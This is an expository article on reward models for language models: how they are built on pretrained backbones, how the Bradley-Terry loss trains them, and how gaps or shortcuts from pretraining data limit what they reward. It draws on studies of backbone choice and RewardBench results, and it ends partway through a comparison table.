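# How Pretraining Data Shapes What a Reward Model Can Detect and Reward

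## What a reward model is and how it is built from a language model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response to it and returns a number that estimates how good the response is. Developers of large language models use that number to pick the best of several answers, or to train a model so that its later answers score higher. For some mathematics and code, they can simply check whether the result is correct or the program passes its tests. General requests have no such check, as *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) notes, so developers still depend on a learned score for those.

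The method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI and Anthropic used to train ChatGPT and Claude. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes RLHF as two steps. Crowdworkers compare pairs of texts, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. In the early experiments on language models, in 2019, people chose among four completions at a time. Later work used pairs, first for summaries and then for general question answering and chat. Lambert and colleagues complained that reward models did not get the scrutiny that chatbots did, since companies rarely released them. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) were able to test more than a hundred for *RewardBench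 2*.

### The language model underneath

Almost every reward model for text is built from an existing language model, whose training begins with pretraining. Developers gather a pretraining corpus, a very large body of web pages, books, code and other text, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

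The model learns a great deal during pretraining, even though nobody labels the text as good or bad. To assign a high probability to "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is", the model has to encode that fact in its weights in some form. It also has to encode Python syntax to predict code and Finnish word endings to predict Finnish text. The model has less to learn from when the corpus contains little text of a given kind.

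Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. A reward model can start from a language model taken either before or after post-training, and this starting model is called its backbone.

At each token in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, which summarises what the model has extracted from the text up to that point. In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta with eight billion weights, the list has 4,096 entries, and a final output layer converts it into one value for each of roughly 128,000 possible next tokens.

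### From backbone to reward model

To make a reward model, developers remove that output layer and put a scalar head in its place. This is a small linear layer that multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token once the model has read both, w is the head's list of weights, b is an optional constant, and r(x, y) is the score. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new head has about four thousand weights. The remaining weights, about eight billion minus those in the discarded output layer, come from the backbone.

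The new head starts with arbitrary values, so its first scores are meaningless. The model is then trained on preference pairs, each of which has one prompt, two responses, and a label marking one response as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). The labels may come from people, other language models, or automatic checks such as comparison with a known answer. The reward model scores both responses, a loss function measures how badly the two scores fit the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Training usually updates the backbone as well as the head, so the backbone's hidden states change too.

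Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 is a typical reward model built this way. It was the most-downloaded dedicated reward model that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined. The company Skywork made it by training the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B on 80,000 pairs.

Some designs freeze the backbone and train only a new head. Wang and colleagues computed the hidden states once, stored them, and trained the head on them. Their head is more elaborate than a linear layer because it produces a spread of possible scores for each response. Their backbone had already been through one round of reward training. When the backbone is frozen, the head can use only distinctions that the stored hidden states already contain.

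### The Bradley-Terry loss

The standard loss rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts two scores into a probability that the first response is the better one:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The sign ≻ stands for "is better than", exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number z into the range between 0 and 1. If y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

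L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where log is the natural logarithm. Training minimises the average of L over all the pairs.

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the model gives the chosen response a probability of σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69 of being the better one. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the label were reversed, the labelled outcome would have a probability of 0.31 and the loss would be about 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability of the labelled outcome, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A pair that the model already separates widely and correctly therefore hardly changes the weights.

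The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and a 7 from one reward model can't be compared with a 7 from another.

The formula also assumes that each response has one true position on one scale, but people often disagree about which response is better. If seven annotators in ten prefer the first of two answers, the average loss over their labels is lowest at a gap of about 0.85, where the probability is 0.7. A small gap can therefore mean either that opinion is divided or that the model cannot tell the answers apart. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on a well-known preference dataset from Anthropic. In another dataset, where several people rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, they found ratings at least two points apart for 43% of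 the answers.

### Reward models that write out their judgement

A generative reward model keeps the backbone's output layer and produces text. It reads the prompt with one or more responses, writes a critique or a chain of reasoning, and ends with a verdict, such as which response is better or a score out of ten. Developers can train a model for this with preference data, or they can prompt a capable assistant for a judgement, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. A prompted judge has been trained on no preference pairs beyond those in its own post-training. Writing out the reasoning takes more computation than producing a single score, but it lets the model work through intermediate steps and use outside help. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge checklists, reference answers and a program that runs code, and the judge uses whichever fit the case.

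### Choosing answers and training models

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N. The policy, which is the language model whose outputs we want to improve, generates N responses to a prompt. The reward model scores each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. Generating more candidates can improve the result, but with diminishing returns. On a set of tasks with checkable answers, Wang and colleagues found that their reward model's average result rose from 51.2 with two candidates to 57.4 with sixteen, but only to 57.6 with thirty-two. Results for some of the other reward models they tested levelled off or got worse at large N, because the response with the highest score was increasingly likely to be wrong.

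Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The objective, in the form Chen and colleagues give, is to find the policy weights θ that maximise the expected score:

maximise over θ: E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from a set of prompts D and y from the policy π_θ

The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats over many thousands of rounds. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started.

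The choice of reward model affects how well the trained model performs. Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same prompts with three reward models. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the starting model scored 59.4 and the three trained versions scored 71.5, 73.6 and 74.8.

### How researchers test reward models

Training a policy to evaluate a reward model is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly test reward models directly, on answers whose quality they already know. The first widely used test of this kind was *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in March 2024. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model is correct if it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing is correct 50% of the time. The items fall into four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), and many of the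 rejected responses have a small, verifiable flaw such as a bug or a wrong fact.

RewardBench is now largely saturated. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) lists several open reward models that score 93% to 95% on it, and shows that a rise from about 80% to over 90% does not reliably go with better results on newer tests. The paper also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data, so the leaderboard provides little evidence about what different base models contribute.

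The successor, RewardBench 2, is designed to be harder. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, so models are less likely to have trained on them. In five of the six domains, the reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model earns credit there for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the gaps among the right answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

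| Domain | Prompts | What marks a right answer | Top dedicated reward model in 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No hallucinations or other factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Correct solution, from school physics to college calculus | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as the request warrants | 96.7 |
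| Focus | 495 | Stays on the question asked | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Any one of several equally valid answers | 81.2 |

The last column belongs to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led Malik and colleagues' table with an average of 84.1.

The benchmark is a limited test of knowledge. With 160 prompts, chance alone moves a middling score by about four points either way, so small differences in the smaller domains mean little. Two language models independently judged the factuality of each answer, and the benchmark's makers kept a label where both agreed and spot-checked the results. An error that neither model could recognise may have been labelled accurate, so the test probably understates gaps that language models share. It also has no domain for code or for languages other than English, so evidence on those has to come from elsewhere.

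When the Skywork model appeared in July 2025 and beat its rivals on every benchmark its developers tested, the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* raised the possibility that reward modelling was "an essentially solved problem". Progress on RewardBench 2 since then looks slow. In June 2026 Chen and colleagues reported that a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 81.1 on its own and 85.0 with their checklists and tools, compared with 84.1 for the Skywork model. Adding criteria written for the individual test items raised the score to 86.0. The published judges that *VERA* (2026) used for comparison in October 2026 were all from 2025 or earlier, and the best scored 82.1. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which covers 188 tested systems, lists the benchmark as not saturated. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, which might well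 score higher.

### Trillions of tokens and millions of pairs

A reward model learns from a large pretraining corpus and a much smaller set of preference pairs. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and training the first Skywork model added 80,000 preference pairs to that. Wang and colleagues trained one of their models on 273,000 pairs, while Liu and colleagues collected 40 million and kept 26 million for Skywork-Reward-V2.

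If each pair has 1,000 tokens, counting the prompt and both responses, then 80,000 pairs contain 80 million tokens, and the pretraining corpus is nearly 190,000 times as large. Even 26 million pairs would contain only 26 billion tokens, a little under a five-hundredth of the corpus. Each label records only which of two responses is better, which is at most one bit of information, so the labels on 80,000 pairs would fit in ten kilobytes.

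A dataset's size is a poor measure of its influence, though. Training on preference pairs comes last, and in the usual setup it can change every weight in the network. It also trains the score directly, whereas pretraining involves no score. A few thousand pairs might be enough to teach a model to score polite answers above rude ones, if it can already recognise politeness. It is much less clear that they could teach it which of two drug doses is correct. How much of a reward model's judgement comes from the preference pairs, and how much from the pretraining text?

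## How a gap in the training text becomes a gap in the score

The scalar head has only one input, the hidden state, so whatever the backbone learned from its pretraining text has to reach the score that way. For two responses to the same prompt, the constant b cancels and the gap between the scores is

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = w · (h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂))

If the two hidden states are identical, the gap between their scores is zero for every w. The model then gives each response a 0.5 probability of being better, whichever one the annotator chose. No number of labels can change that while the backbone stays frozen.

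In practice, two different texts almost never produce the same hidden state. Suppose one answer gives the dose of a drug as 5 mg and another gives it as 50 mg, and the pretraining corpus contained nothing about the drug. The hidden states will still differ because the numbers differ, but the backbone lacks a direction in its hidden states that separates right doses from wrong ones across many drugs. A head trained on such pairs can learn to score smaller doses higher, or it can memorise the pairs, but neither helps it score answers about drugs outside the training pairs.

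Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what a single training step does when only the head changes. After a step on a pair with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, the score of some other response y′ to a prompt x′ changes by

Δr(x′, y′) = η (1 − p) · h(x′, y′) · (h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r))

Here η is the learning rate, and p is the probability that the model gave to the labelled outcome before the update. The new response's score rises if its hidden state lines up better with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. The backbone's arrangement of hidden states, learned before any training on preference data, therefore determines which unseen responses benefit from a label.

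### Missing, unread and outweighed features

A quality such as factual accuracy can fail to raise the score for three reasons. The backbone may not represent it. The backbone may represent it but the head may give it no weight, perhaps because the preference pairs rarely differed in accuracy. Or the head may give accuracy some weight but give more to something else, such as length or a confident tone. These failures look alike in the scores, since in each case the reward model scores a wrong answer above a right one, but they need different remedies.

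To find out whether a feature is missing, researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict that feature from the hidden states of a frozen model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for preference pairs that subtracts the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's, labels the result 1 and its negative 0, and fits a separate logistic regression for each layer of the network. To probe for accuracy, researchers could use pairs of right and wrong answers and test the probe on questions left out of its training data. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found that a similar probe ranked answers to factual questions better than the models' own output probabilities did.

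A probe's result can mislead whether it succeeds or fails. A probe may succeed by memorising accidental cues, so *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the field, recommends control tasks with shuffled labels. It also warns that a model may encode a feature without using it. A probe may fail even when the model has the information, because that information sits in an earlier layer or in a form that no linear classifier can read.

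Low accuracy on human preference labels is especially hard to interpret, because it could come from features missing in the backbone or from disagreement among annotators. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained a probe on 32,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and it picked the preferred reply in about 61% of held-out pairs. *OR Else* (2026) put a million-weight head on a frozen, compressed one-billion-weight Llama model and reached only 60–61%, even on its 8,000 training pairs. If two annotators agree on only 63% of pairs, the figure that Wang and colleagues cite for Anthropic's data, then even a perfect predictor of majority opinion would match between 63% and 75% of the individual labels. A probe for something checkable, such as the correct dose, doesn't have this problem.

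If the probe finds the feature but it doesn't affect the reward model's score, the natural test is to keep the backbone frozen and add preference pairs that differ in that feature. The feature should then start to affect the score. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a linear head on a frozen vision-language model could make a strong reward model, and that the training comparisons determined which signals the head extracted. Models with similar benchmark scores had different specialisations.

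Razin and colleagues found a large effect of this kind, although they trained all the weights and not just the head. They built reward models from six language models with one to eight billion weights. When trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, the reward models ranked 75% of held-out chat pairs correctly. When trained on mathematics solutions instead, they ranked 97% of held-out mathematics pairs correctly but only 50.5% of chat and code pairs, which is no better than guessing. The language models could evidently support judgements about chat, but the mathematics pairs had not taught the reward models to make them.

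Comparing answers matched in style can show whether a reward model has learned a feature that style outweighs. If the model scores the answer with the right dose higher when both answers have the same length, format and tone, but scores the one with the wrong dose higher when it is longer, then the model has learned something about doses and length is overriding it. If the model does no better than chance on the matched pairs, length was not the main problem.

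In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness to answers, one at a time, while keeping the content roughly constant. They then asked people to judge the resulting pairs. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork's preference data, disagreed with the human majority on 39% of the pairs on average, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. Some of the bias was visible in the training data. When only one response in a pair used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Further training on preference pairs that marked the answer with the added feature as worse cut the average disagreement to 32.5%, so most of it remained.

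Benchmarks can hide the same problem. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for superficial cues, found that length and formatting often distinguish chosen from rejected responses in RewardBench 2's Focus domain, so some of the very high scores there may reflect style. Correcting one cue at a time may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that training pressure can shift from length to a correlated cue, such as flattery or expressed confidence.

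### What a weak feature costs

Pretraining text that covers a subject thinly may leave a feature weak instead of missing. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 requires a score gap z with σ(z) = 0.9, so z = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. If the two responses differ only in accuracy, the weight on that feature times the difference must equal about 2.2, so a smaller difference requires a larger weight.

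| Difference in the accuracy feature | Weight needed | Square of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 483 |

Several things discourage the larger weight. Developers often use regularisation, a penalty on large weights that usually grows with their square, so the penalty here is a hundred times as high. A weight of 22 also magnifies noise. If responses differ by 0.2 along the same direction for unrelated reasons, their scores differ by 4.4, twice the gap that accuracy should produce. Label errors, like disagreement between annotators, also shrink the target gap in training. With one label in five wrong, that gap falls to about 1.4.

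The model also learns the weak feature slowly. By Razin and colleagues' formula, a training step widens the score gap in proportion to the square of the feature difference, so a difference of 0.1 produces a hundredth of the progress that a difference of 1 does. If the chosen answers are usually longer as well as more accurate, and length is a strong feature, the weight on length grows first. Once the model can rank most pairs correctly by length, further training does little to increase the weight on accuracy.

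This becomes a problem when the cues conflict. If accuracy adds 2.2 to the right answer's score but length adds 3.0 to the wrong answer's, the right answer scores 0.8 lower, and the model gives it a probability of only 0.31.

### When training changes the backbone too

All of this is strictly true only of a frozen backbone. Some developers update every weight, as *CRISP* (2026) does for reward models of cultural propriety. Others use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Either method can build a missing feature in the backbone, or enlarge a weak one so that the head no longer needs a huge weight.

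Even so, the hidden states that the backbone starts with still seem to matter a great deal. Razin and colleagues checked this by comparing explicit reward models, which have a scalar head, with implicit ones, which have no head and use the language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model assigns to the response, π_ref(y | x) is the probability it assigned before training, and β is a constant. The two kinds can share a backbone, preference data and a loss function, and differ only in how they compute the score.

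In one experiment, the researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one agreeing phrase can lower the probability of others that mean the same, which directly hurts an implicit model. An explicit model generalises because the backbone already gives the paraphrases similar hidden states. A tiny preference set was enough here because pretraining had supplied the feature, and the explicit model only had to learn from the labels to reward it.

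The advantage didn't extend to new subjects. After training on general chat, explicit models were ahead on held-out chat (75% against 65%) and on paraphrased or translated chat (67% against 60%), but behind on mathematics and code (62% against 72%). Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The result at least means that a low score in some field can come from how a reward model computes its score from its backbone, so a low score alone is weak evidence of a gap in the training text.

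*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) compared two judges that shared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen backbone and differed only in how they got a probability from it. One used the model's own next-token probabilities, and the other used a head trained for general decision making. On a small model's answers to math problems, the first judge had a Brier score of 0.106 and the second had 0.077. The Brier score is the average squared error of a probability, so lower is better.

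Changing the backbone freely can also do harm. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on labels from a weaker model and then probed their hidden states. The hidden states predicted human preferences up to 4.9 percentage points better when the training method kept them closer to the pretrained ones than they did after ordinary training.

### Learning a rule and learning a fact

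There is good evidence that preference pairs can teach a reward model a skill that its backbone lacks. Razin and colleagues trained reward models from Pythia-1B, a small open language model, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The explicit models ranked 98% of unseen pairs correctly. The implicit models ranked 99% correctly but could not generate a single correct cycle. Pythia is unlikely to have learned much about this task from its pretraining text.

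The conditions were unusually favourable, however, because every pair tested the same rule, every label was correct, and the prompt contained all the information needed to check the answer. By contrast, learning the right dose of one drug reveals little about the right dose of another.

Research on fine-tuning suggests that new facts are much harder to add. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) trained a model on both facts it already knew and facts it didn't. The model learned the unknown facts substantially more slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to state falsehoods about other things. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge from pretraining. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on facts about new individuals quickly damaged the model's knowledge of earlier ones, and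 that mixing old facts back into the training data only partly prevented this.

Both studies trained models to produce answers, not to score them, so their findings apply to reward models only by analogy. Reward models probably do worse than the analogy suggests, because a preference pair gives less information than a stated fact. The label marks one response as better but doesn't identify which of their many differences was the reason.

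### When the model learns a shortcut instead

Preference data usually supports several explanations of the same labels. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied which explanation a model adopts. They built classification tasks with a target feature that always determined the label and a spurious feature that usually accompanied it. They varied the share of training examples in which the spurious feature appeared without the target feature and so pointed to the wrong label. They also measured how easily a classifier could extract each feature from the model.

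In a test with sequences of ten numbers, the spurious feature, or shortcut, was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network learned to ignore the 2 with counterexamples in only 0.1% of the training data. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut. Pretrained language models behaved similarly on 20 grammar tasks. The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT. BERT could learn every target feature when there was no competing shortcut, so the shortcut was preventing it from using features it was able to learn. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards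 More Extractable Features*, found much the same pattern when they trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning.

An experiment that varied the amount of pretraining text makes it more plausible that ease of extraction causes a model to choose one feature over another, which Lovering and colleagues did not show. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on one million to one billion words and compared them with the published version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each version on sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the".

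When only one feature fitted the labels, most of the models could detect most of the features, even after little pretraining. When grammar and another feature both fitted, only the model pretrained on 30 billion words chose grammar with any regularity. The others needed counterexamples, and those with less pretraining needed more of them. The model pretrained on one billion words switched to grammar when counterexamples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched at between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on one million never fully switched.

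The experiment used small models and simple tasks, and the larger models were trained on the larger corpora, so the text may not explain the whole effect. Still, it suggests that thin coverage can cause problems well before a feature is missing from the backbone. A backbone that represents the feature may still rely on a shortcut during fine-tuning, unless the preference data contains enough pairs in which the feature and the shortcut point to different answers. For drug doses, that means pairs in which the longer, more confident answer is wrong.

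Preference pairs that never vary a feature can't correct the weight a reward model gives it. In the simple linear model described in *LEVI* (2024), a feature that is absent from the fine-tuning data keeps its weight from pretraining, even when that weight is misleading. Something similar may help explain why *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found lasting differences in values between reward models with different backbones but identical preference data.

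## Reward models trained on the same preferences from different backbones

Few research groups can afford to pretrain a language model, so the cheapest way to look for effects of pretraining is to train reward models from several publicly available backbones on the same preference data and compare them. By December 2024, developers had explored the choice of backbone very little, and about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench started from a Llama 3 model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama 3 was a good default.

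The researchers trained reward models from 40 chat models made by ten developers, with between 0.5 and 10.3 billion weights. The preference data came from HelpSteer2, about 10,000 examples in which people rated answers for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They trained each backbone in two ways. One used the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers. The other, called regression, trained the head to predict the ratings and used a weighted sum of the predictions as the score. They tuned the learning rate separately for each backbone so that settings chosen for one model would not worsen another's results.

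The table compares the Llama model in each size group with the best alternative, by RewardBench score.

| Size of backbone | Training | Llama model | Best alternative | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.2 1B: 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B: 69.9 | 14.3 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.2 3B: 56.9 | Qwen2.5 3B: 70.5 | 13.6 |
| 6 billion or more | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.1 8B: 68.7 | Qwen2.5 7B: 76.1 | 7.4 |
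| Under 3 billion | Regression | Llama 3.2 1B: 67.8 | Qwen2.5 1.5B: 78.6 | 10.8 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Regression | Llama 3.2 3B: 77.7 | Qwen2.5 3B: 80.8 | 3.1 |
| 6 billion or more | Regression | Llama 3.1 8B: 83.2 | Gemma 2 9B: 88.1 | 4.9 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 14%", shown in the first row, overstates the effect of model family because the Gemma model has 2.6 billion weights and the Llama model only 1.2 billion. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is closer in size to the Llama model, beat it by 11.0 points.

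The Bradley-Terry results are also erratic. Regression gave a higher score for 37 of the 40 backbones, often by 15 points or more, and the researchers report more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry training. The two methods also rank the backbones differently. Microsoft's Phi-3-small came second with Bradley-Terry and thirtieth with regression, while Falcon3 10B came third with regression and scored only 57.7 with Bradley-Terry. With so few pairs, a low score may mean that the backbone was hard to train rather than that it lacked relevant knowledge.

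The same backbone can score much higher when trained on a larger preference set. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a similar comparison on 82,000 preference pairs, some from HelpSteer2. With the Bradley-Terry loss, Qwen2.5 7B reached 92.0 on RewardBench, against 76.1 in the 40-model study. This 16-point difference exceeds every gain in the table. Increasing Qwen2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters added only 3.2 points, although RewardBench leaves little room for improvement at that level.

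### Predicting which backbone will do well

Training 40 reward models twice took about 4,500 GPU hours, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a way to choose a backbone without training it. They gathered the backbones' results on 33 common benchmarks and compared them with the reward models' scores. Results on several benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with those scores. The most consistent was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool language models.

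A high correlation across 40 models doesn't make a benchmark good at finding the best few. The researchers measured this with the overlap between two top-k lists:

C(k) = (number of models in the top k on both the benchmark and RewardBench) / k

If a benchmark's five best models include two of the five best reward models, C(5) is 0.4. Many benchmarks fell short of even that. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict RewardBench scores from all the benchmarks together, with a penalty that removes unhelpful features. Five features survived:

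- MBPP+ and HumanEval+, two tests of writing short Python programs
- ToxiGen, a test of recognising implicit hate speech
- IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, such as a word limit
- the number of weights in the backbone

For k between 5 and 10, the regression's top-k lists overlapped with the true top-k lists 18% more on average than the most highly correlated benchmark's lists did. That advantage may shrink on new backbones because the researchers fitted the final version of the regression to all 40 models.

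The five features could reflect what RewardBench tests rather than knowledge of code that carries over from a backbone to its reward model. The benchmark has a safety category, and 69% of the items in its reasoning category are about code. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Five underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in the benchmark results, so a strong correlation with a coding test could largely reflect general ability.

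### Estimating the pretraining mix from likelihood

Most developers do not disclose what their pretraining corpora contain. Ahrabian and colleagues tried to estimate it from the models themselves, using SlimPajama, a public corpus with labelled sources. They sampled 200,000 documents from each of five sources (GitHub, books, arXiv, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange), a million in all, and measured how well each model predicted them:

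S(D, N) = (1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to N

D is a document, tᵢ is its i-th token, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the ones before it. N is at most 2,048 because the researchers cut longer documents. A score of −2 means the geometric mean probability of the correct next tokens is e⁻², or about 0.14. Scores closer to zero mean better predictions.

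Averaging within each source gave five numbers per model. Adding these to the five earlier features cut the regression's average error in predicting RewardBench scores from 3.2 to 1.7 percentage points. This is the study's most direct attempt to link reward models to pretraining text, but likelihood is a weak measure of what a model was trained on.

A model can predict a document well without having seen it. Python files share so many conventions that a model trained on some of them will predict the rest fairly well. Seeing an unusual book once among trillions of tokens, on the other hand, may have little effect on the model. Ahrabian and colleagues used a model called Crystal as a reference because its developers had trained it on every SlimPajama document exactly once. Its scores still differed between sources. They suggest that similar documents elsewhere in the corpus caused this, but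 some kinds of text may just be more predictable.

The score also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models give the same document the same total log probability, −1,000. If one tokenizer splits the document into 500 tokens and the other into 625, the scores are −2.0 and −1.6, although both models predicted the text equally well. Stronger models also predict almost all text better, so the five averages partly measure general ability.

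For the regression, the researchers saved computation by giving every model in a family the scores of its largest member, provided that the developer had trained both on the same amount of data. The five scores can therefore identify the family, so they could improve the predictions through anything its members share, including architecture and post-training. Ten features are also a lot for 40 models at most, so some of the improvement may come from chance patterns in the sample. The result is compatible with an effect of the pretraining mix, but it would look much the same if families differed only for other reasons.

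### Crossing backbones with preference sets

Malik and colleagues varied both the backbone and the preference data, which let them compare the effects of each. They trained 120 reward models for RewardBench 2, all with the Bradley-Terry loss. One preference set, the Tulu mix, has 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled. The other, the Skywork mix, has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets.

Some of the backbones come from Tulu 3, for which Ai2 post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models and published the intermediate versions. The 8B model went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimisation (DPO), and then reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers. DPO trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives the best run for each backbone after training on both preference sets.

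| Backbone | Math | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Instruction following | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 57.9 | 73.3 | 60.6 | 89.8 | 38.8 | 88.9 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 62.8 | 75.2 | 64.0 | 86.0 | 38.8 | 85.5 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 61.7 | 76.4 | 62.8 | 86.4 | 40.0 | 84.8 | 68.7 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 61.7 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 89.6 | 44.4 | 90.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 71.6 | 74.7 | 87.6 | 79.8 | 44.4 | 81.4 | 73.3 |
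| Tulu 70B SFT | 67.8 | 80.8 | 83.1 | 86.9 | 36.9 | 77.8 | 72.2 |
| Llama 70B Instruct | 69.9 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 41.9 | 86.5 | 76.1 |

In mathematics, the Qwen 7B backbone led Llama 8B by 9.9 points, or 18 of the 183 problems, a gap that is probably not due to chance. It led Llama 70B by only three problems, so the two are effectively level. Matching a backbone ten times its size is still remarkable, and it fits the strong mathematics results of the Qwen chat models.

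On factuality, by contrast, the five smaller backbones scored between 73.3 and 76.4, a spread that chance could produce on 475 prompts, while the two 70B backbones scored about 81. Both sizes of Llama 3.1 were trained on a corpus of roughly 15 trillion tokens, so a difference in the text probably does not explain the gap between them. The larger model probably retains more of the same text. A reward model can therefore miss an error even when the relevant fact was in its backbone's pretraining corpus.

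The choice of preference data had a larger effect on factuality than the choice among the smaller backbones did.

| Backbone | Factuality, Tulu mix | Factuality, Skywork mix | Factuality, both | Math, Tulu mix | Math, Skywork mix | Math, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 74.3 | 62.9 | 73.3 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 72.6 | 63.2 | 75.2 | 63.4 | 57.9 | 62.8 |
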